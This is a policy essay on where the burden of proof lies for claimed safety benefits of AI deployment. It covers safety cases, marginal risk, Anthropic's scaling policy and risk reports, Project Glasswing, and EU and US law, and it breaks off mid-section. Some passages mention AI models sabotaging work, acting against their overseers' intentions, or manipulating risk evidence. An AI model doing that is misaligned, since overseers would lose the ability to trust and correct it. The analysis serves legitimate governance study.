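# Burden of proof for claimed safety benefits in AI deployment decisions

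## What a claimed safety benefit is

A claimed safety benefit is a reduction in harm elsewhere that a developer offers as a reason to accept the danger of deploying an AI system. Deployment means releasing the system to users, whether they are the general public, a few chosen customers or the company's own staff. A developer can also defend a deployment without claiming such a benefit, by arguing that little is likely to go wrong.

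Computer security is the clearest recent case. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme does much the same with a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic claimed that Glasswing gives important defenders "an asymmetric advantage" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026). As of May, neither company had released its model to the public, because they lacked safeguards against large-scale misuse. A model that helps defenders find flaws can also help attackers find them, so anyone who defends a wide release on safety grounds has to claim that the defenders gain more.

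### Low risk and offsetting benefit

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has put safeguards in place. The usual defence of a deployment is that residual risk is low. The most developed form of that defence is the safety case, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case sets out objectives (what must be true for the system to count as safe enough), arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope (the conditions under which the case holds).

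Their illustrative sketch of such a case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The evidence includes test results, a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far later add-ons could raise its capabilities. The case lapses once the model improves past a stated margin, and the developer then has to write a new one.

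Inability of this kind is one of four lines of argument described in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024). A developer can also argue that monitoring and other controls would stop a capable system from causing a catastrophe, that the system would reliably behave well even without such controls, or that credible AI advisers have judged it safe. *Safety Cases* predicts that developers will rely on inability at first and on the other arguments as systems grow more powerful. All four arguments address only the danger from the system, so none gives the developer credit for harm the system prevents.

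Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers designed the method for mature technologies, that it is less valuable when risks are numerous or hard to model, and that it cannot rule out unknown risks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases need attention throughout a system's life. These criticisms concern how well a safety case measures residual risk, but even a perfect safety case would leave open whether the deployment makes anything else safer.

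Let R be the expected harm that a deployment adds after safeguards, T the most added harm that the decision-maker will tolerate, and B the expected harm that the deployment prevents. A safety case is meant to show that R < T. A developer that relies on a claimed safety benefit argues instead that B > R, meaning that the deployment prevents more harm than it adds. A harmless program that prevents nothing satisfies only R < T. B can exceed R even when R is far above T, so a very dangerous system can have a net safety benefit and still fail the safety case. A developer therefore gains the most from claiming a benefit when its safety case is weak.

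Risk managers do recognise offsets of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues cite a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if equal or greater risk reductions "have been achieved elsewhere". As they state it, the principle applies to reductions that have already happened, while a developer seeking permission to deploy is usually describing future reductions. Ziosi and colleagues also find that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time and often don't state their criteria for combining them.

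### Burden, standard and counterfactual

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a safety case, as Buhl and colleagues describe the method, the reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the developer gives convincing arguments that it is safe. So if testers cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, the doubt counts against the developer. Clymer and colleagues propose that reviewers read a "risk case" against the system alongside the developer's safety case, which they compare to putting the system on trial.

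The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker accepts a claim. It is separate from the risk threshold, which is how much risk is tolerable. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period of a deployment, but that figure does not determine how sure anyone must be of the estimate. Suppose two developers both estimate 0.05%, one after months of adversarial testing and the other after asking its staff. Both estimates fall below the threshold, but under a demanding standard of proof the decision-maker would accept only the one based on testing. The standard can also change with circumstances. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, generally calls for a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, but for "very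 high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the research behind the risk assessment, because those systems might by then be able to manipulate the evidence.

A claimed safety benefit has to be measured against a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the deployment. Clymer and colleagues define harm with a similar comparison, saying that an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe occurs and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. If defenders would have repaired a flaw in the same week anyway, the deployment prevented nothing. The counterfactual also depends on what the developer assumes others would do. Anthropic argues in version 3.1 of its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe. That argument assumes rivals keep going, and a reader who expected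 them to slow down as well would reach a different answer from the same facts about the model.

### Static and dynamic benefits

A static safety benefit is a reduction in harm that the deployed system produces as it stands, and that observers can see soon after use begins. In the first month of Project Glasswing, for example, about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Techzine, and Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Each bug that Cloudflare fixes before an attacker finds it removes a way for attackers to get in, without anyone having to invent anything further.

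Someone still has to write and install the repair, though. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws found by the project had patches, and that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its account. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he also denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. If he is right about that, the benefit is smaller still, because defenders could have found many of the same flaws with tools they already had.

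A dynamic safety benefit depends on later learning, on research, or on changes in what other people do. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argues, among other examples, that a company at the frontier can develop protective techniques, make them cheap enough to use in a competitive business, and then "export" them to other developers. One such technique is Constitutional Classifiers, part of Anthropic's published work against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should refuse. This route makes the rest of the industry safer only if the technique works and rivals adopt it sooner than they otherwise would have.

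Dynamic effects can also be harmful. The same report acknowledges that Anthropic's commercial success may draw investment into AI and help other developers build powerful systems without matching safeguards. Anthropic says it "isn't obvious" whether faster development raises or lowers risk overall. If an account of B includes the research a deployment funds, the account of R should therefore include the AI race the deployment may speed up.

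### Why safety benefits need separate treatment

AI systems may speed up medical research, raise incomes or help people learn, but these are not safety benefits. Anthropic's February report lists work of this sort, including discounts for non-profit organisations and tools for genomics, in the same chapter as the company's contributions to safety. Anthropic draws on the whole chapter in judging that the benefits justify the risks.

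Weighing a benefit such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of catastrophe means comparing unlike things, so a decision-maker has to say openly how much of one is worth how much of the other. A safety benefit, by contrast, is an amount of expected harm, as the risk is, so it seems natural to subtract the benefit B from the risk R and look at what remains.

The difference between R and B is only as reliable as the weaker estimate, and R may come from months of testing while B comes from a forecast in a few paragraphs. A deployment may also protect some people while endangering others. Even if preventing a hundred small thefts avoided the same expected losses as one attack on a power grid would cause, a regulator could reasonably refuse the trade. Ziosi and colleagues note that harms from frontier AI range from economic loss to physical injury and violations of rights, and may not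 be commensurable. Calling everything "safety" makes that problem easier to miss. It also means that a developer gains as much by overstating B as by understating R by the same amount.

### Who decides, and what they can see

Usually the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker rules on it. Today the decision-maker is often the developer's own management. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer, who receive the company's risk report and the internal criticism of it. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, normally learn of the decision afterwards. However, they must explicitly approve it if it relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, which holds that a system adds little risk because other developers'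 systems already pose the same risk. Other companies disclose less about the process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer half marks for its release protocol because the document does not fully explain who makes the decision or on what basis.

An outside auditor sees what the developer agrees to share. Under Anthropic's policy, an external reviewer receives the risk report with only legally required redactions, while the public reads a redacted version. The reviewer publishes a commentary but has no veto. The reviewer's access can be informative. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Anthropic had based a key judgement in the February report mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. But external review is not routine. When Anthropic published its next risk report in August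 2026, the Trust had not used its power to request one, as thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A regulator can obtain any information the law entitles it to demand, and it can also set the threshold for acceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues observe that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic favours a system in which third parties decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

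All of these people are better placed to judge the risk than the benefit. A developer's executives know more than anyone about what their model can do. But whether a hospital installs a patch or a rival copies a safety technique depends on events outside the company. The executives have no special insight into those events, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way.

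### A hypothetical: the flaw-finding model

A hypothetical developer has trained a model to find flaws in software and wants to sell access to any paying customer. The model would run on the developer's own servers, so the developer could monitor its use, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model entirely. Filters would refuse open requests to attack someone else's system, but they would work less well when an intruder asks the model to check a program for flaws, because an honest owner would word that request the same way. The developer could restrict access to vetted defenders but would earn less. Rivals are building similar models, and nobody outside those companies knows when they will release them.

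The developer's static claim is that defenders will find and patch flaws sooner than they otherwise would. Its dynamic claim is that the revenue, and the experience of watching the model in use, will improve its safety research. It has not committed to spending any particular share of the revenue on that research.

Attackers may also gain, because finding a flaw is quicker than repairing it. Anthropic's May update on Glasswing explains that the software industry's convention is to publish a new flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update before attackers strike. Few people check reports and write patches, and Techzine's account of Glasswing identifies their limited capacity as the bottleneck. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, from the British research institute BISI, argues that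 faster discovery is likely to increase the number of known but unpatched flaws, and that this favours attackers in the near term because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to secure the whole system.

Criminals already use commercial models for such work. Anthropic (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 it disrupted misuse of its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, including for cyber operations. Only one case involved its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models, and it was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Restricted access to Mythos may partly explain why there were no others. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of misuse, and they exclude any misuse it didn't notice.

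## How developers and laws weigh safety benefits now

Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic promises to explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits of its AI systems justify their risks.

Ordinarily, the policy requires only that explanation. It sets no standard of proof for benefits, gives no method for estimating them, and doesn't require Anthropic to compare them with what would have happened otherwise. It also doesn't separate safety benefits from medical or economic ones. The rules on risk are much more detailed, and require Anthropic to specify each threat, report test results for each model, list its safeguards and discuss how well they work.

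This procedure is fairly new. In May 2025 Anthropic was still promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This tests whether R is below T, and no benefit, however large, could make up for failing it. Version 3.0 of its policy replaced the promise in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the old policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The changelog for the four revisions since February records no change to the benefit provisions.

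### When the determination happens, and who makes it

Anthropic does not have to determine before each release whether the model's benefits justify its risks. It does so in Risk Reports, which cover every model on public release at a cut-off date up to 30 days before publication, and some internal models. Customers may therefore have used a model for months before Anthropic publishes its determination. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not call for an analysis of its benefits. A developer with the same policy could start selling the hypothetical flaw-finding model after explaining the risks, and defend the claimed benefit in its next scheduled report.

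Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve a report that relies heavily on a marginal risk argument, but their approval isn't required when claimed benefits play a major role. If Anthropic judged a model's risk to be substantial but wanted to keep it on the market because the benefits were larger, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve that reasoning on their own, as long as it did not also rely heavily on what rivals were doing.

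### The February 2026 determination

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, contains the first determination under the new policy. The company rated the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risks from sabotage by AI models and from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". For novel chemical and biological weapons, it rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Given these ratings, it concluded that its development and deployment to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to carry out "a number of potentially beneficial activities".

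Anthropic puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses of AI, tries to make safety practices cheap enough for other developers to copy, and informs governments and the public about what AI can do. It argues that informing them helps even if no rival changes its practices. It also says it counts only its own contribution, not the effects of the industry as a whole. That is a step towards a proper counterfactual, but the chapter does not estimate how much of the work others would have done in Anthropic's place.

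The list of examples contains very few numbers. Anthropic gives non-profit organisations a discount of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors over 28 days, but neither figure measures a safety benefit. The company describes its safety work by naming methods and tools, such as Petri, an open-source program for auditing models, and Clio, a system for studying how people use AI while preserving their privacy. It says that other developers now widely use some of its methods and that Clio has inspired similar work elsewhere, but it doesn't say how much harm any of this has prevented.

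If the risk really was that low, little evidence of benefits may have been enough, because the benefits only have to exceed the risk. Anthropic writes that if risks rise, the benefits section "may become more load-bearing" and may go into more detail.

The determination also includes a caveat about accelerating AI development elsewhere, and Anthropic gives reasons it could do harm or good. Faster development leaves researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous, and governments less time to regulate. It might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. Anthropic gives these effects no weight and calls the matter difficult to analyse. But acceleration could easily be bigger than every other item in the calculation, so the conclusion holds only if the net effect of acceleration is good or fairly small.

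### The August 2026 determination

In its next report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This category covers models that act against their overseers' intentions while doing important work. In a later system card, the document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. The August report also disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had taken place over eleven months without the filters against bioweapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

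According to thezvi, Anthropic again concluded in the report that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Its updated list of benefits included the restricted release of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, the company's refusal to give way on surveillance and autonomous weapons, its support for state safety laws, its work on the character and welfare of its models, and its publication of the risk information itself. thezvi summarizes the argument as a claim that Anthropic's good example, safeguards and openness make up for its part in advancing AI capabilities. He sees some merit in several of the items, but he thinks the company "cannot be objective" about the total.

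A higher risk can leave the answer unchanged if the benefits were already far above the risks or have also grown. But Anthropic didn't quantify the benefits in February, and thezvi's list for August gives activities rather than amounts, so an outsider can't tell how much further the risk could rise before the test would fail. Anthropic covers the risks in much more detail. The misalignment chapter alone in its August *Risk Report* (2026) takes up more than 60 pages and sets out its case in eight numbered claims.

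Glasswing's place on the list raises another difficulty because, as thezvi observes, cyber attacks are not among the report's core threats. He finds this odd but understands the argument that such attacks are not catastrophic enough on their own. If that argument is right, most of the attacks Glasswing prevents are not catastrophic either. Anthropic could count both the attacks its models make easier and those they help stop, or leave out both, but counting only the second group would make the balance look better than it is. Part of the credit Anthropic claims is for delaying a general release. That delay lowers the model's own risk, so it belongs in the estimate of R, and adding it to B as well would count it twice.

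### What outside reviewers examine

External reviewers in Anthropic's process must consider a set list of topics: whether a report gives enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, whether they disagree with any key claims, how the company could reduce the risks further, and whether the redactions are reasonable. The list does not include benefits. A reviewer could still challenge the risk-benefit determination as a key claim, since Anthropic commits to sharing every section with at least one reviewer. But under the policy, the company is to choose reviewers with experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities, which would not help much in judging whether a rival adopted a safety technique because of Anthropic or would have done so anyway.

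METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which is about risk. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has questioned the method of Anthropic's risk reporting but affirmed that the risk is low. This gives some support for a low estimate of R but is not evidence about B.

Outside review is compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic classes as "highly capable". A model reaches that class if it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. In November, *Anthropic har aktiverat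 en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), on the Swedish site Techkoll, cited the Financial Times in reporting that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. If this means that the company now has a highly capable model, its next significantly redacted report will need an outside reviewer, although the reviewer would still have no specific duty to examine the benefits.

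### The marginal risk argument

A marginal risk argument lowers the estimate of R on the grounds that other developers' systems already pose a danger. A system's marginal risk is the total risk with the system in use minus the total risk without it.

Each developer can be right about its own marginal risk while the total risk is unacceptable. Suppose two companies sell models that could each help a terrorist group build a weapon, the group needs only one of them, and the chance of an attack this year is 1%. If only one company withdraws its model, the group uses the other and the chance is still 1%. Each company's marginal risk is therefore zero, and so is their sum, even though withdrawing both models would reduce the chance of an attack to zero.

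The total risk can also rise with each release, even if every developer follows the rules. If regulators allow any release that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth, the first developer can take it from 1% to 1.1%, and the next developer measures its own contribution against 1.1%. After ten releases that each add the full tenth, the risk is about 2.6%.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. In the February report, Anthropic assessed both the risk its systems add to everyone else's and the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example of the two companies, the second measure gives 1% for each, so the danger is still counted. However, the policy has no rule that a high figure on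 this measure blocks a deployment.

If Anthropic judges that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and justifies going ahead partly by its marginal effect on that risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and set out the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including its ability to contribute to safety research and policy.

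This is the only part of the policy that specifically lists safety benefits to analyse, and most of them are dynamic. These dynamic benefits would therefore count most when the risk was highest, and they are also the hardest to check. Even here, the policy does not require any particular kind of evidence. Anthropic's February ratings put the risks as low by both measures, so it did not need the extra analysis.

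The two halves of such a case are also in some tension. The marginal argument assumes that rivals will carry on whatever Anthropic does. The claimed dynamic benefits assume that rivals will change what they do because of Anthropic, by copying its safety techniques or accepting rules it helped make practical. Both assumptions could be true, since a company that would never stop selling its models might still adopt a cheap filter. But a developer that relies on both should explain why its rivals would respond to its example in one respect but not the other.

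### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic considers competitors because it believes that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and work for the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

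This is a serious objection to judging each company as if it were the only one. In the two-company example, withdrawing one model achieves nothing, and if the company that withdraws had the better filters, the terrorists' task may get easier as customers move to its rival. But the argument only works for a developer with better protections than the companies that would replace it. Most developers probably believe this about themselves, and if several act on that belief, they all go ahead, including those that are wrong.

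The argument also depends on a forecast that rivals would not slow down. thezvi thinks Anthropic's success has pushed competitors, OpenAI in particular, to work harder. If he is right, a pause by the leader would remove some of that pressure. He also notes that OpenAI paused training runs for two weeks in the summer of 2026 without losing to China. Two weeks is too short to show the effects of a six-month or year-long pause, but it is evidence that a developer can stop briefly and remain competitive.

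Anthropic has tried to deal with the problem by making promises that depend on what competitors do. If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

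Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one of them is careless. A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise. Each duty to delay also begins only once Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is free to continue if it can't tell what they are doing. This reverses the ordinary safety case, in which doubt counts against the developer. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

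Outside opinion on the change is mixed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that honesty about the limits of what one company can do is better than commitments it would not keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, each developer would next assess its marginal risk against weaker safeguards at other companies.

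The critic Nathan Calvin's complaints against Anthropic include the loss of the old commitments and a company comment that "you can't do safety from second place". thezvi reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company, including delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering biological questions. Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They don't show whether the world is safer because Anthropic stayed at the frontier, which is harder to establish.

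### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The frameworks that the other large American developers published in 2025 are mainly about whether risk is acceptable. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions require evidence about risk and competitors, but not about any benefit. The second company in the terrorism example could satisfy the condition about overall risk, because its model leaves the chance of an attack at 1%.

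Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, requires a safety case before the general release of any model that reaches a capability level the company has marked as dangerous. An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate. A claimed safety benefit would not help meet that requirement.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserves its most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely" enable one of a set of catastrophic scenarios. A model that gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere would presumably fall outside that category. Meta cites potential benefits to society as its reason for developing advanced AI, but it defines its risk thresholds by harm alone.

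### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The article does not mention benefits, so a provider has no express way to offset a risk by showing that its model prevents harm elsewhere. Providers can demonstrate compliance through the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk and agree to go ahead only if their models meet them, which is again a comparison of R with T in which the developer chooses T.

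Article 46 of the Act does allow for safety benefits. It covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category for uses such as running critical infrastructure, which normally have to go through a conformity assessment before sale. A national authority may allow such a system onto the market early for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life and health. The authority, rather than the developer, decides whether those reasons apply. The permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue in the meantime. The exception does not extend to the duties in Article 55, but it shows that a legislature can recognise an urgent benefit without letting the developer decide whether it is real.

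California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. The developer still makes that decision, and the law's duties do not mention benefits. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knowingly understates the risk can break the law. SB 53 has no equivalent rule for overstated benefits, though an exaggeration that also misleads people about the risk could still be a violation.

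Anthropic makes its risk-benefit determination under a voluntary policy. The company says it uses "catastrophic risk" there in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. According to thezvi, one of Calvin's complaints is that the separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

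The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a stricter rule, which would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The word "unreasonable" could have made a model's benefits relevant, since people often accept a risk from a medicine that they would not accept from a toy. A court or regulator would then have had to decide what counted as evidence of those benefits. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended Act follows California's approach of requiring disclosure.

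Federal law may replace some of these state rules. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law. Calvin says the draft "seems to create an enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a deployment. thezvi, who also criticised the draft, did not think it clearly better than passing nothing. If Calvin has read it correctly, the government would have to prove that a system was too dangerous, and a developer might never have to prove a safety benefit.

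## Who must prove the benefit, and how strongly

Several writers on AI risk want the opposite of the rule Calvin sees in the draft federal bill. They mostly discuss claims that a system is safe, but much of their reasoning also applies to claimed benefits.

### The case for putting the burden on the developer

*Affirmative safety*, by Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), proposes that developers of high-risk AI systems should have to show regulators that they are keeping each major danger below a limit set by the regulators. Example limits include 1 in 100,000 for a global security crisis caused by AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock, though these figures are only illustrative and have no time period. They argue mainly from precedent, such as the requirement that nuclear reactor designers show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.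 They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned after the Challenger disaster that a fault which had not yet destroyed a space shuttle might still do so on the next flight. Similarly, testers who find nothing wrong with an AI system haven't shown that it is safe.

In *Taking control*, a set of proposals dating from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) argues that companies' voluntary scaling policies reverse the normal burden of proof by letting development continue until auditors find clear evidence of danger. Anthropic later demanded a strong argument about risk, which partly answers this objection, but the objection still applies to benefits.

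One reason to place the burden on developers is that they know the most about their products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) models drug approval as a case where the company knows whether its drug works and the regulator does not. An AI developer is less likely to know whether a claimed safety benefit is real, because that depends partly on what others do, but it controls access to the evidence. It holds the usage records, and nobody can run a trial of an unreleased model without its permission. Even when the developer doesn't know the answer, it can usually find out more easily than anyone else.

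The developer profits from approval whether or not the benefit is real. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk was acceptable. The same incentives affect their estimates of benefits.

Much of the harm, meanwhile, would fall on other people. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) uses an economic model to show that firms can adopt a dangerous technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage it does. The paper's example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. In the flaw-finding example, the developer collects the revenue, while a hospital that never bought the model may be attacked. If the hospital had to disprove the claimed benefit, it would also bear the consequences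 of the developer's uncertainty.

Splitting the burden would also be easy to exploit. If developers had to prove their systems were safe but regulators had to disprove claimed benefits, a developer that failed to prove safety could assert a large benefit. Merger law avoids this by making the merging companies prove the efficiencies they claim.

### Objections to the developer's burden

Miotti admits that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Critics say that if nobody can meet the burden, the rule amounts to a ban. Or regulators might avoid a ban by accepting thousands of pages of paperwork, which would favour large companies without making anyone safer. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", a term *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision.

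This is a good argument against demanding certainty, but a burden of proof can be paired with a much lower standard. A developer can also still get approval the ordinary way, by showing that its system poses little risk, without proving any safety benefit. The rule is meant to refuse developers that can show neither, and it gives companies a reason to invent better methods of proof.

Putting the burden on those who say a system is dangerous also has problems. "Risk cases", which argue that a system is dangerous, were designed to replace safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* reports that the British Ministry of Defence and others reviewed and rejected them. This counts against relying on a risk case alone, though it doesn't rule out using one alongside a safety case, as Clymer and colleagues suggest.

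A more serious objection is that refusing approval can also lead to deaths. If the flaw-finding model would have helped a hospital fix its software before an attack, the patients harmed in that attack are victims of the refusal, although nobody will be able to identify them. Regulators may overlook these patients because the public is more likely to blame regulators for a disaster they allowed than for a benefit they prevented. The threat of legal liability can also discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law.

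A decision-maker should count the harm from refusing a useful system when deciding how much proof to demand, but the developer can still be the one who has to supply that proof. Wrongly refusing a system is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A regulator can reverse a refusal next month if better evidence arrives, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't get them back.

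Developers can also complain of a double standard if a regulator may refuse a deployment because of a forecast harm but will not count a forecast benefit in its favour. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so estimates of the risk rest on forecasts, and Koessler and colleagues call such estimates "highly unreliable". Gans goes further, saying that the evidence for AI's benefits is already better than the evidence for its harms, although he is mainly thinking of productivity gains.

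The developer is right that forecasts of benefit should count as well as forecasts of harm. A benefit with a 30% chance of being real should count as 30% of its full value, and a regulator who counts every speculative harm but no speculative benefits is being cautious both in what it includes and in what it leaves out. But a developer is more credible when it says that its own model is dangerous than when it says that the model will do good, because admitting danger goes against its interest. The decision-maker has less reason to discount a forecast of benefit if it comes from an independent source, or if the forecaster has been right about earlier models.

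### The break-even rule

How likely does a claimed benefit have to be before a decision-maker should accept it? Let H be the expected harm that earlier sections called R. Let B now be the harm that the deployment prevents if the developer's claim is true, and suppose that it prevents nothing if the claim is false. If the probability that the claim is true is p, the expected value of approval is pB − H. Refusal is worth zero, so the decision-maker should approve only if

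p > H/B.

Suppose the flaw-finding model has a 2% chance of enabling an attack that causes a loss of 500, in whatever units the decision-maker uses for harm. Then H is 0.02 × 500, or 10. If defenders patch as quickly as the developer says, the model prevents losses of 25. The break-even probability is 10/25, or 0.4.

The break-even probability is 40 percent, lower than "more likely than not", because wrongly refusing loses more than wrongly approving. If the decision-maker approves and the claim is false, the expected loss is 10. If it refuses and the claim is true, it gives up a net gain of 15. The break-even probability is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, or 10/25, so it already accounts for the people whom a refusal would harm.

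The answer depends heavily on the estimate of risk. If the chance of an attack is 5% rather than 2%, H is 25, and deployment would bring no net gain even if the benefit were certain. A developer therefore can't make up for poor measurement of its risks with good evidence about benefits.

The rule also assumes that the harm is the same whether or not the claim is true. For a flaw-finding model it probably isn't, because slow patching both reduces the benefit and leaves attackers more time. If H is 10 when the claim is true but 15 when it is false, the break-even probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

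A developer can also make its claim seem to need less proof by exaggerating the benefit. Raising the claimed benefit from 25 to 100, for example, cuts the break-even probability from 0.4 to 0.1. But p is the probability of a benefit of the stated size, and a benefit of 100 is less likely than a benefit of 25, so the decision-maker has to lower p for the bigger claim. It also helps if the developer has to commit to a number before it collects the evidence. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) studies contracts of this kind, in which a developer states the size of the effect before running an experiment and the buyer wants the claim to reflect what the developer really knows.

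### When verification pays

A decision-maker can often test a claim before deciding, for example by having a group of defenders use the model under observation. Suppose such a test passes 80% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and the decision-maker initially gives the claim a probability of 0.5.

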